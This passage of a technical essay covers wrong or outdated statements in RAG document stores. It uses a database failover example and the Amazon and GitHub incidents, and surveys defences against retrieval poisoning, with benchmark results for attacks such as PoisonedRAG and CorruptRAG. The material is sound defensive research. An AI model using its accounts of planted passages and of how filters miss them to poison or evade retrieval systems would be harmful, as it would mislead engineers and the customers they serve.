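All three customers receive a confirmation. The company then keeps using the new primary, which has no record of Ana's camera or Cara's cancellation. The link in Ana's email opens Ben's order for a kettle. Her card may have been charged, but the warehouse never receives her order. It also ships the goods that Cara cancelled.

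Going back to the old primary would restore Ana's order and lose Ben's, along with every order placed since 10:04. Copying the missing records from one database to the other wouldn't work either, because two different orders have the number 1001. Someone could give Ana's order a new number, but her email and the payment company's records would still contain the old one. Cara's order needs a separate decision, since the warehouse may already have packed it. Percona's instructions for this situation begin with keeping only the primary that has the latest data, but here each database has changes that the other lacks.

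Following the correct order, the engineer would stop writes at 10:00, wait for the replica to copy the last changes, and then promote it. Ana, Ben and Cara would all notice the small outage, because they would see error messages for a minute or two and have to try again.

### Why a failed failover can look healthy

In *Reproducing split brain on CloudNativePG*, Sivko (2026) produced the same kind of damage with real software. CloudNativePG runs PostgreSQL databases and promotes a replica automatically when the primary fails. Sivko cut the primary off from its replicas and from the software that managed it, but left it connected to client programs. A separate database recorded every write confirmed to the clients.

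With the default settings, the software promoted a replica after 38 seconds, but the old primary kept accepting writes from its existing clients for another 177 seconds. Sivko then restarted one client, which connected to the new primary, so for 99 seconds both databases accepted writes. He repeated the test with settings that stopped the old primary before the promotion.

| Result | Default settings | Old primary stopped first |
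|---|---|---|
| Time during which both databases took writes | 99 seconds | 0 seconds |
| Confirmed writes missing afterwards | 291 | 21 |
| Confirmed writes whose number now belonged to another client's record | 562 | 109 |

In the first test, clients received 1,472 confirmations after the two histories diverged, and 58% of those writes were later missing or had their number assigned to another record. Stopping the old primary first greatly reduced the damage but did not prevent all of it, because the isolated primary had already accepted writes for 34 seconds that no replica received. The Orders runbook's precondition, that the replica has copied every change, therefore matters even when the steps are in the right order.

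Sivko's company, Coroot, sells monitoring software. He reports only one run with each configuration, so the exact counts would vary. His most useful observation for runbooks is that the system looked fine afterwards. All three databases showed as ready, the surviving data had no duplicate numbers, and the database logs contained no errors. The loss was visible only in the separate record of confirmations.

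An engineer who followed the old Orders steps could therefore close the incident believing the steps had worked. The incident record would list them as the fix, and a tool that compared the assistant's advice with the recorded fix would show a match. Unless someone traced Ana's complaint back to the failover, the company would have new evidence for a wrong procedure.

GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) shows how much work a split between databases can cause even when engineers discover it quickly. After a 43-second network failure, GitHub's failover software promoted databases on the US West Coast that lacked several seconds of changes stored only on the East Coast. Engineers noticed within minutes, but by the time they were planning the repair, the West Coast databases had accepted nearly 40 minutes of new changes.

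GitHub decided to protect the data even though this would prolong the outage, and its service stayed degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes. One of its busiest database clusters had 954 writes on the East Coast that were missing from the West Coast. Staff had to work out which of these they could reconcile automatically and which they would have to discuss with users.

The failover software worked as configured, but GitHub's applications couldn't work properly with databases on the other side of the country. No AI assistant or faulty wiki page caused this incident. Promoting a healthy replica is generally sound, but it was a poor step for this system, and a general runbook could easily omit that exception.

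### The Amazon incident of March 2026

Amazon said in a public statement that one of several recent incidents on its retail website and app involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said it had fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance.

Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI". It blamed a user error by an engineering team and said its systems had allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have. Faulting the systems is reasonable, because one person's mistake should not be able to affect many customers. But calling the cause unrelated to AI is hard to reconcile with the rest of the statement, which describes an engineer acting on bad advice from an AI tool. That advice can explain why the engineer made the mistake, even if missing safeguards explain why it spread.

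The statement responded to a Financial Times report about a meeting on recent outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carried the report, says a briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected a large part of the system. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg's Fortune article, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), says the Financial Times had also seen a later version of the note without the reference to generative AI.

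Amazon disputed this, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its claims. The disagreement is partly about scope, since the briefing note described a trend over several months, while Amazon's statement covers a few outages within one week. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the Financial Times article, adds that the note didn't specify which incidents the group would discuss.

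They also disagree about what changed afterwards. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon told Fortune this was untrue (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day rule requiring two people to review every change to about 335 critical systems. If that rule applied whether or not engineers used AI, Amazon could have tightened its reviews and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI-assisted changes.

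Accounts of the incident often connect it to a nearly six-hour outage that left customers unable to check out or see prices, but Amazon attributed that outage to a software code deployment and described the incidents as separate and unrelated. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the outages and the wiki advice as one story, and the headline of Roytburg's article attributes the website crash to the advice.

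The documents NDTV describes also distinguish the two incidents. The one on 2 March, partly triggered by Amazon's AI tool Q, showed customers wrong delivery times and led to about 120,000 lost orders. The outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders and followed a change released without the formal approval process. Amazon says that AI tools were involved in only one incident, so the wiki advice probably contributed to the one on 2 March, though this is an inference from two accounts and neither states it directly. Citing the 6.3 million lost orders as the result of an outdated wiki page almost certainly confuses the two incidents.

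### What would count as a documented case

To trace an operational failure to a contaminated document store, an investigator has to establish that the page was wrong, that the assistant's answer came from it, and that someone acted on the answer. Amazon's statement is valuable because it asserts all three in a single sentence, but it doesn't identify the wiki page, the advice or the engineer's action.

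The word "inferred" also leaves some doubt about where the error began. The tool may have repeated an outdated instruction, as the Orders assistant did with version 4.8, or it may have drawn a wrong conclusion from a page that never gave that instruction. In the second case, updating the page would have helped only if the new text made that conclusion less likely.

An incident report can leave out the first two links. If Amazon had published only its finding of user error, nobody outside the company would know that a wiki page was involved. Other reports of operator error may omit the same detail, especially if the investigators never asked where the operator got the instructions. The number of public cases is therefore a poor measure of how often this happens.

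Companies use assistants for such work. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks on a company's systems. One security chief, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed a language model to automate parts of the response to incidents, such as an alert that an account has logged in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Another participant gave a model a device's documentation and then asked it to process the device's log file.

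The same security chief's company also used a RAG system to train new employees, particularly in an office with high staff turnover. New employees probably gain the most from such a system, but they also have the least experience to help them recognise an outdated step. A longer-serving colleague might remember, for example, that the company changed its failover procedure in March.

Experiments could measure how often people catch such errors, but they usually measure speed and documentation quality. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, Xie (2025) asked whether an assistant that follows runbooks shortens incident resolution time, and whether an automatic review afterwards makes the runbooks more specific. Neither question addresses what engineers do when the runbook is wrong. Researchers could test this directly by giving engineers a simulated outage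 and a runbook with two steps reversed, then counting how many notice the error before running the steps.

Ahmed and colleagues showed that outdated medical advice can overturn most of a strong model's correct answers, but they didn't test whether a doctor would have acted on the resulting answers, which evidence about models alone can't show.

### Official guidance for physical systems

Government agencies have done more than warn people to check answers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025 by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, is joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries. Operational technology refers to computer systems that control physical equipment, such as dams, water treatment works and traffic signals.

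According to the guidance, AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information. Operators who act on that information might create unsafe conditions, damage equipment or halt production. An outdated document can also lead a model to give false instructions without inventing anything, so eliminating hallucinations would not fully address the agencies' concern.

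The guidance defines safety as physical safety, so it covers a pressure limit in a water treatment works but not a retailer's database failover. It is advice to the owners of critical infrastructure, who may also have separate legal duties.

The agencies allow for some uses of AI in a plant, such as recommending maintenance or supporting an operator's decisions. They say that language models typically work on business networks with data exported from the control systems. They want a person involved before AI actively controls equipment. When a system only makes recommendations, CISA suggests putting them through the plant's existing process for approving changes.

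In an emergency, an assistant meant to support a decision can in effect make it. If the assistant tells an operator to open a valve, and the operator has 30 seconds to respond and no other source to consult, the operator formally decides but the outcome depends on the assistant's answer. To keep the decision with the operator, the plant has to provide both enough time and an independent way to check the answer.

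The guidance recommends training staff to validate AI output against independent sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. These sources show the state of the equipment itself, so an error in a manual can't affect them. In the Orders example, the equivalent would be to query the old primary to see whether it still accepts writes.

Another recommendation is that operators ask for clear documentation of how the AI reached its output. This would help less with contamination, because an assistant could accurately name an outdated manual as its source.

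The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may miss critical information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skill to run equipment manually. They recommend keeping a way to return to manual control or traditional automation if the AI fails. That fallback depends on the skill they warn staff may lose, so operators need regular practice without the assistant.

### Speed against time to check

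There is a strong case for using an assistant in an emergency. In *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, Rossi, Filomeno and Mariani (2026) studied RAG with troubleshooting procedures from Fincantieri, which builds complex naval systems. They explain that finding the right procedure during a critical incident can be slow because the procedures are numerous and long. In their experiments, RAG helped operators respond promptly to the symptoms of a failure, but they concluded that operators need to cross-check its recommendations before acting.

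*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, reports much larger time savings for Nissist, an assistant that suggests steps from troubleshooting guides. In tests with on-call engineers, Nissist cut the time to bring an incident under control by 98.93% for simple incidents and 94.85% for hard ones, compared with manual work.

Savings that large leave time to verify the steps. An engineer who spent five minutes checking them in the hard incident would still finish in eight minutes instead of 60. But if managers come to expect every incident to end in three minutes, engineers won't have time to check. The survey also notes that troubleshooting guides are often outdated and inconsistent in quality, which was part of the reason for building Nissist.

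The assistant should be compared with an engineer under stress, who also makes mistakes. At three in the morning, an engineer might open the old Orders page through an ordinary search or forget to stop writes. The assistant can recall every step and doesn't get tired, but its answer doesn't show the "deprecated" banner that an engineer could see on the old page. Whether the assistant reduces errors overall depends on how often each of these problems occurs, and measuring speed doesn't show how often they do.

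A simple calculation shows when a check is worth the delay:

p × d × H > c × t

Here p is the probability that the answer contains a harmful error, d is the share of such errors the check would catch, and H is the harm caused by acting on one. On the other side, c is the harm caused by each minute of delay and t is the number of minutes the check takes.

Suppose that 5% of answers contain a harmful error and the check catches half of these errors. If the check takes three minutes during an outage that costs $1,000 a minute, it costs $3,000.

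| Situation | Cost of a harmful error | Share of errors caught | Expected saving | Worth the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting a web server that stores no data | $5,000 | 50% | $125 | No |
| Failing over the Orders database | $200,000 | 50% | $5,000 | Yes |
| Failing over Orders, but checking only the cited page | $200,000 | 5% | $500 | No |

All these figures are invented, and a company is unlikely to know the first two probabilities accurately. But the table shows why one rule for every incident would work badly. If an engineer can easily undo a step, it may be best to act quickly and try again. But an error in a database promotion does serious damage, which grows with every order that either database accepts.

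The last row shows the weakness of checking an answer against its own source. Opening the cited page may take as long as testing the live system, but it catches few errors if the page is wrong. Querying the old primary is a much better check and might take only ten seconds, at a cost of about $170 in this example.

The formula assumes that each minute of delay does the same amount of harm, which isn't true of every emergency. When a tank is overheating in a plant, a two-minute check might do no harm if the tank is safe for ten minutes, and cause a disaster if it is safe for only one. When there is no time to check during the emergency, someone has to check the procedure beforehand. PostgreSQL's documentation advises written procedures and regular switching between the primary and the standby, partly because this tests whether failover will work when needed. If engineers followed the assistant's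 instructions during a planned switch on a test copy of the system, they could discover the reversed steps before any customer placed an order.

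## Finding, containing and correcting wrong statements

A planned failover can expose reversed steps in one runbook, but a company can't test every page in its wiki this way. Other defences keep errors out of the document store, keep them out of search results, change how the model writes its answer, or give a person a chance to notice the mistake. Most have a drawback, because a check that removes wrong pages tends to remove some correct ones too.

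### Owners, review dates and approval

Suppose the company adds a short record to each Orders page.

| Field | Entry on the current page | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The Orders team | A reported error that nobody feels responsible for fixing | An error that nobody reports |
| Review date | 1 September | A page that has slowly gone out of date | A change to the service on 2 September |
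| Validity interval | Release 5, until release 6 comes out | An old page that turns up in answers about a new release | A statement that was wrong from the start |
| Approved by | A second Orders engineer | A typing error or false value in a new edit | A true statement that becomes false without any edit |

Reviewing every page on a fixed schedule takes a lot of time. For a wiki of 5,000 pages, reviewing each page twice a year for ten minutes would take about 1,670 hours, roughly one person's working year. A reviewer in a hurry may also renew the date without checking the page, which makes an outdated page look current. It makes more sense to review failover runbooks often and office directions rarely.

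Reviewing the wiki after each release works better than reviewing it on a fixed schedule. When the Orders team releases version 5.2, someone can search the wiki for the exact text "4.8" and correct every page that contains it. This takes minutes, but it misses screenshots and pages that only mention "the current version".

The validity interval may be the most useful field for the assistant, because large models handled a stated end of validity far better than a date alone. The software has to copy the interval into every passage, or the splitter will separate it from the text it applies to.

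An approver who knew the service would probably have stopped the "Orders upgrade notes". An approver from another team might have asked the assistant which version was right and received 4.8 again.

### Registers of approved documents

A company can also keep a register of approved documents and limit search results to them. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested this on building regulations. The register held a hash of each approved file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits them. This was the most effective defence in the study and blocked every passage from the planted documents.

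Some attacks still worked because LightRAG, the system in the test, stores more than passages. While indexing, it also extracts the entities and relationships that a document mentions and stores written descriptions of them. All of these attacks went through the descriptions, which the register didn't cover.

The same gap affected a genuine amendment that wasn't on the register. The filter withheld the amendment's passages, but their wording reached the model through the descriptions in 14 of the 16 measurable cases. Other text that software generates from a page, such as a summary or an introduction added to each passage, could get past a filter in the same way unless it carries a record of its source.

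A register also can't distinguish a false new document from a genuine amendment, and new amendments are what users of building rules most need. Nor does it stop authorised people from adding wrong statements, even in good faith, as the engineer who wrote the upgrade notes did. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a paper on document stores that constantly take in new files, cites RAGShield, a system that checks where documents come from. Those checks weren't enough against an insider with a valid key.

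### Contradiction scans and live values

Before anyone asks a question, software can look for errors by searching the store for statements that contradict each other. Comparing every pair is impractical in a large store, because 10,000 statements form about 50 million pairs. CLAIRE, a system described in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), instead searches for related passages and uses a model to check whether they conflict. A person then reviews the results. The paper estimates that about 3.3% of facts in Wikipedia conflict with other information there.

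At that rate, someone would have to examine 330 statements in a store of 10,000, though a company wiki could have a very different rate. A scan would probably find the two Orders client versions. It can't find a wrong endpoint that appears on only one page, or an error that every page repeats.

Comparing the wiki with structured data can catch some of those errors. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) compared answers from tables with records in Wikidata, a public database of facts. It found real conflicts, but also missing records, facts from different dates, and facts recorded at different levels of detail. For example, "5.x" on a company's wiki page and "5.2" in its package registry would differ only in level of detail. The system also produced false alarms when the model wrote a faulty database query.

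The company could stop writing down values that change often. The Orders page could contain a lookup that reads the client version from the package registry whenever someone opens the page, so nobody would have to remember to update the number. But if the indexing software saves the page as plain text, it also saves the number the lookup returned that day. The assistant therefore has to run the lookup when it answers instead of retrieving the saved number.

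A lookup can query the wrong system, such as a test registry, or fail during an outage, when an engineer needs it. If the lookup fails, the page should show the last value and when it was read. Lookups also work only for facts that a system records. No database can supply the reason for stopping writes before promoting a replica, so someone still has to write and check that part of the runbook.

### Re-ranking by date

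In search, a filter can exclude old releases, and VersionRAG showed how much it helps to limit a search to the named version. Ahmed and colleagues tested a softer method that moves newer documents up the ranking. Each of their test questions had one current and two outdated documents in the index. Their software took the four documents most similar to the question and rescored each one:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement

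Similarity is the cosine similarity between the document and the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. Replacement is 1 if the document contains explicit wording that one piece of advice replaces another, and 0 otherwise.

The table shows the poisoning rate before and after re-ranking. These rates appear to cover all 100 legal and 87 medical questions, including those the model could not answer without documents.

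| Subject and model | Accurate dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

With accurate dates, re-ranking lowered the rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. That is a useful gain for a simple formula, but more than half the answers were still wrong. Without dates, no change was significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never put the current document first in any subject, so it did worse than similarity alone.

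Ahmed and colleagues also report an idealised test of a rule favouring recent documents. The rule reduced the number of affected answers from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to none for Claude, but the researchers don't regard this as a realistic estimate.

All three Orders pages date from the same year. If the software used only years, they would be equally recent, and the current page would come first because it mentions that it replaces the old one. Suppose instead that the software uses months and that these three pages are the whole index.

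| Page | Date | Similarity | Recency | Replacement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old page | January | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0.435 |
| Current page | March | 0.85 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.775 |
| Upgrade notes | May | 0.84 | 1 | 0 | 0.920 |

Re-ranking by date moves the current page above the old one, as intended, but it puts the upgrade notes first because they are the newest page. The dates are all accurate, but the notes contain the old version number.

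### Filters that look for planted text

Many published filters try to recognise false passages from the text itself. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) rebuilt several of these filters and tested them on four document collections. The table shows how often each blocked genuine passages and how long it took per question on a desktop processor. A server with a graphics card would be faster.

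| Filter | What it looks for | Genuine passages blocked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Wording that a small language model finds improbable | 0.3% | 0.5 s |
| Duplicates | Exact or near copies | 3.9% | Under 0.001 s |
| RAGDefender | Groups of similar passages | 5.7% | 0.02 s |
| RAGuard | Uneven text or unusual similarity to the question | 9.8% | 0.5 s |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Clusters of closely related passages | 24.4% | 0.1 s |
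| Consistency check | Passages that contradict one another | 42.0% | 7.3 s |

A false alarm matters most when a fact appears on only one page. If the current Orders page were the only source for 5.2, a filter that blocks 24% of genuine passages could remove that page from about one search in four.

Developers often can't make this comparison from the original papers. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the setting the developers recommended.

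Kumar and Sahaym also found that many tests were too easy. In at least eight of the 21, the planted passages contained the exact question, which real documents rarely do. When they removed the question and changed nothing else, the search still returned 93% of the planted passages for their target questions. RAGuard, which had missed 19% of them, now missed 76%.

A filter can also rank passages well but still miss most planted ones because its threshold is poorly set. Kumar and Sahaym built their own filter and tested it on planted medical passages. When they padded those passages to a normal length, the filter still scored a planted passage as more suspicious than a genuine one about 95% of the time. But at the threshold it used, its miss rate rose from 0% to 98.6%. Moving the threshold to allow 5% false alarms would have reduced the miss rate to 32%.

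The study explicitly excludes fluent false statements from a legitimate source, which are what the Orders pages contain. Some of these filters could make the Orders answer worse. The consistency check keeps the largest set of passages that don't contradict one another, so with three passages for 4.8 and one for 5.2, it would remove the 5.2 passage, which is correct.

*GuardRAG* (2026) describes a method that removes duplicates and then prunes suspiciously tight clusters of passages, because planted passages written for one question tend to resemble each other. Old and current versions of a wiki page also resemble each other, so the method might discard both, or treat the current page as a duplicate of the old one.

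### Voting among passages

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, took a different approach with RobustRAG, which doesn't try to identify the false passage. It limits how much any one passage can affect the answer. The version for short answers has four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or replies that it doesn't know.
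2. The software extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
3. It discards keywords with low counts.
4. The model writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages.

For multiple-choice questions, the method takes a majority vote. Xiang and colleagues can then prove that some answers will not change. Suppose an attacker can add m false passages, which push the same number of genuine ones out of the results. If the leading answer among the remaining genuine passages is ahead by more than m votes, the false passages cannot overturn it, whatever they contain. The versions for longer answers use the same idea but need more complicated proofs.

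In RobustRAG's main tests, one of ten passages was false. On recent news questions, Mistral 7B with the keyword method answered 71% correctly with clean passages, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, the answer would provably stay correct whatever the false passage contained. This guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were false. The success rate of PoisonedRAG's attack fell from 80% to 15%. Across the tests, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

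The table applies a simple majority vote to the Orders client version.

| Passages | Votes for 5.2 | Votes for 4.8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct, one false | 4 | 1 | 5.2 |
| One current page, three copies of the old value | 1 | 3 | 4.8 |
| One wrong page and nothing else | 0 | 1 | 4.8 |

In the first row, the four correct passages have a lead of four, so one false passage can't change the result. The keyword method, however, has a default threshold for short answers of 20% of the number of answers, capped at three. With five answers, the threshold is one, so "4.8" survives alongside "5.2" and the model has to choose between them. A threshold of 40% would remove "4.8".

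The second row describes the passages that the Orders search returned: two overlapping passages from the old page, one from the upgrade notes and one from the current page. A vote among them gives the wrong answer by three to one. Counting each page once would reduce the margin to two to one. If the notes recorded that their number came from the old page, the software could count those two pages as a single source, and the vote would be tied, which is a good reason to ask a person.

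Xiang and colleagues assume that useful correct passages outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person couldn't work out the answer from the passages alone. They had web search in mind, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. Their method also ignores dates because attackers can fake them, but when the mistakes are honest, dates are often the best evidence available.

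Voting does not protect internal facts that appear on only one page, as the Orders endpoint and many emergency phone numbers do. A single false passage can tie with a correct page, and if the page itself is wrong, its answer is chosen because no other passage contradicts it.

The keyword method also loses the order of steps in a procedure, because it sorts the surviving words alphabetically before the model writes the final answer. That puts "promote" before "stop", although the model might restore the right order from general knowledge. Xiang and colleagues also leave to future work questions whose answers combine facts from several passages, as failover answers usually do.

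### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared seven defences under the same conditions. Seven of the 13 attacks are designed to produce a chosen false answer, and the other six to make the system refuse to answer. Each type of attack had 100 target questions, which GPT-4o mini answered using five retrieved passages. The table shows results on Natural Questions for PoisonedRAG's plain assertion and the more fluent version of CorruptRAG's claimed update.

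| Defence | What it does | False answer, plain assertion | False answer, claimed update | Correct answer, claimed update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 88% | 4% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before the search | 62% | 83% | 4% |
| InstructRAG | Makes the model work out which passages to use | 57% | 62% | 37% |
| AstuteRAG | Compares passages with prior knowledge | 58% | 69% | 23% |
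| RobustRAG | Answers from passages separately | 31% | 26% | 46% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes improbable wording | 60% | 89% | 4% |
| Norm filter | Removes passages with unusually long embeddings | 61% | 89% | 4% |
| TrustRAG | Removes clusters, then changes how the model answers | 5% | 4% | 70% |

The two pure filters did almost nothing, and TrustRAG did much better than the rest. But judging by the search scores, planted texts filled nearly all five places in the prompt. TrustRAG answered 70% of those questions correctly, probably mostly from GPT-4o mini's prior knowledge. The model would have no such knowledge of the Orders endpoint. RobustRAG's guarantee didn't apply here because the false passages outnumbered the correct ones.

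The benchmark also gives a rough idea of how much the defences reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. One attack, Phantom, almost never got its text into the search results, so the system was in effect answering ordinary questions. It answered 99% correctly with no defence, 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG. A company using either defence would accept this loss of accuracy even if it were never attacked.

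Adding correct text to the store made the wrong statements much less likely to succeed. In the original Natural Questions store, most searches found only one passage with the right answer. Zhang and colleagues made two larger versions with more correct passages for each question. The plain assertion's success rate fell from 62% to 11% and then 3%, while the claimed update's fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%.

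Repeating an important fact on many wiki pages helps only while every copy is correct. When the Orders team releases version 6, each page that still gives 5.2 will make the wrong answer more likely, and someone will have to find all of those pages.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, found that defences that looked successful against fixed tests routinely failed against attackers who adapted to those defences.

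*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) argues that the attack success rate doesn't measure other harm, such as changes that a defence makes to answers when nobody is attacking. It also tests a planted passage that misleads the model only when combined with genuine evidence. The Orders answer became dangerous in a similar way, when the model combined version 4.8 with the correct new endpoint.

### Detecting and tracing false answers

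Some methods examine the answer after the model has read the passages. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) trained a detector to distinguish correct answers from answers based on planted text, using the model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text. The detector caught about 98% of the answers based on planted text and raised false alarms on about 1% of the correct ones.

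Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, most of a detector's alerts can be wrong. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 answers come from planted text. The detector would flag 49 of them, along with about 100 correct answers, so only about a third of its alerts would be right. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI don't give their customers. Tan, Luan and colleagues tested it on small models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using public questions and deliberately planted text. If the detector depends on a conflict between the retrieved text and the model's prior knowledge, it may miss an accidental error about a private endpoint.

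Tracing starts after someone recognizes that an answer is wrong. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, which searches for the texts responsible when a user presses a feedback button. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents another tracing system, RAGOrigin. Kumar and Sahaym checked 500 planted texts from its tests and found that all of them contained the target question, while none of the 9,500 genuine texts did. An outdated wiki page is unlikely to contain such an obvious clue.

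A company can do a simpler version if it records which passages the model received for each answer. An investigator can then remove a passage, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. With the Orders pages, removing any one of the three passages for 4.8 might not change the answer, because the other two remain. The investigator has to remove every passage that supports the wrong answer, then examine each page.

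Tracing also depends on someone reporting the problem. The engineer who used client 4.8 with the new endpoint saw no error message, so nobody would report it until a customer or an accountant noticed the wrong prices.

### Showing conflicts and declining to answer

When the search returns pages that disagree, the assistant can include the disagreement in its reply. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) makes the case for this, arguing that an explanation of why an answer is uncertain may be more useful than a single fluent answer. For the Orders client, the reply might be:

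> The pages list different client versions. The page for release 5, dated March, lists 5.2. An older page from January and the upgrade notes from May both list 4.8, but the notes cite no source. The package registry is worth checking before changing the client.

The dates and the missing source give the engineer a reason to doubt 4.8, which three file names alone wouldn't. The reply also includes a place to check that doesn't depend on the wiki. But this approach works only when the search returns both values.

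An assistant can also decline to answer, and *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) sets out rules for when it should. When documents disagree but at least one supports an answer, the assistant should give the best-supported answer and describe the conflict. It should abstain only if the documents, even taken together, aren't enough to answer the question. The rules also include a separate label for conflicts caused by an outdated source.

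Those rules suit most questions, since a refusal would deprive the user of useful evidence, but they are too permissive for a database failover. If two runbooks put the steps in different orders, the assistant should show both pages, recommend neither order, and give the database team's phone number, rather than choose the better-supported order and mention the other in a note.

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, train models to abstain more reliably. Their method separately estimates how strongly the model's prior knowledge and the retrieved passages support an answer, then measures the conflict between them. They report a better balance between answering and abstaining than earlier methods. For a private fact, though, the model has no prior knowledge to compare with the retrieved passages.

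### Checks before anyone acts

A dry run lists what a command would change without changing anything. It can catch a server name that doesn't exist or a command aimed at the wrong database. It would probably miss swapped steps in the Orders failover, because promoting the replica and stopping writes are both valid commands.

A rehearsal on a copy of the system can reveal more, but only if simulated customers keep placing orders during the switch. The team also needs a separate record of every confirmation. In the CloudNativePG experiment, the databases looked healthy after losing data, and only such a record showed the loss.

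A second person's approval helps if that person checks the answer against something other than the page the assistant cited. Suppose each of two reviewers would catch half of all wrong answers. If they work independently, together they catch 1 − 0.5², or 75%. If both rely on the cited page, they will usually make the same mistake, so the second approval adds delay and catches few additional errors.

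The approval request should therefore name an independent check for each risky step.

| Step in the assistant's answer | Weak check | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| Use client version 4.8 | Open the upgrade notes | Look up the supported version in the package registry |
| Use the new endpoint | Open the current page | Send a harmless test request and confirm which system replies |
| Promote the replica | Compare the answer with the cited runbook | Ask the old primary whether it still accepts writes |

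The last check works even if every runbook is wrong. If an agent runs commands itself, the company can build the check into the tool, so that the promotion command is blocked while the old primary accepts writes. This prevents an unsafe promotion whether the bad advice came from an old page, an attacker or a tired engineer.

### Repairing an error

Suppose someone reports that the assistant recommends client 4.8. Correcting only the old page would leave the upgrade notes and any copies in indexes and caches unchanged, so a full repair has to address those too.

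1. Contain the error. Block the known passages from search at once, and warn engineers if the mistake could affect work in progress. This takes effect before anyone has agreed on the correct wording.
2. Trace it. Use the record of retrieved passages to find the pages behind the answer, and look for other answers that used them.
3. Correct it. Confirm 5.2 in the package registry, then update the pages that should remain. If some teams still run release 4, label the old page for that release instead of changing its number.
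4. Remove copies. Search for the exact text "4.8" and for text with the same meaning in other words. Include tickets, slides, agents' instruction files and pages that employees made from the assistant's answers.
5. Re-index the changed pages and delete everything that the software generated from the old ones, such as summaries or LightRAG's descriptions.
6. Clear caches, including saved answers and copies held by outside services, or wait for a synchronisation and confirm that it happened.
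7. Notify the people who received the wrong answer. They may have copied 4.8 into a program, and correcting the wiki won't change that program.
8. Retest with the original question and several rewordings, including one that mentions 4.8. Keep these questions and run them again after each release.

Blocking a whole page also blocks any accurate instructions on it. The old Orders page, for example, may contain the only explanation of how to restart the service. A company could block only the passages on client versions and failover, as long as the rest of the page makes sense without them.

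Step 7 requires the system to record who asked what, and these records can contain private information. The company has to decide in advance how long to keep them. If it deletes them after a week, it can still post a general notice, but it can't identify who acted on an answer from last month.

### Testing with seeded errors

A company can measure its defences by putting known errors into a separate copy of the store. The copy must not synchronise with the real wiki, and no agent that uses it should be able to reach live systems. Otherwise the planted errors could spread beyond the copy.

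Planted errors should resemble the company's real ones. Restoring earlier versions of real pages produces stale statements, and changing a digit or swapping two steps imitates an accidental mistake. Some errors should be contradicted by a correct page, some should appear in several copies, and some should be on the only page about their subject.

Each seeded statement must also be definitely false. When Korn compared four system designs, he excluded 229 questions because the supposedly wrong answer could also have been right. In the Orders case, 4.8 would be a poor choice if one team still correctly used it.

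The following results are invented. The testers seed the copy with 60 errors and ask one question about each. They leave in even the errors that the contradiction scan flags, so that every later stage is tested on the same 60.

| Stage | Errors still present | Share of the original 60 |
|---|---|---|
| In the store | 60 | 100% |
| Returned by the search | 48 | 80% |
| Repeated in the answer | 36 | 60% |
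| Repeated without any warning | 30 | 50% |
| Approved by a reviewer | 18 | 30% |

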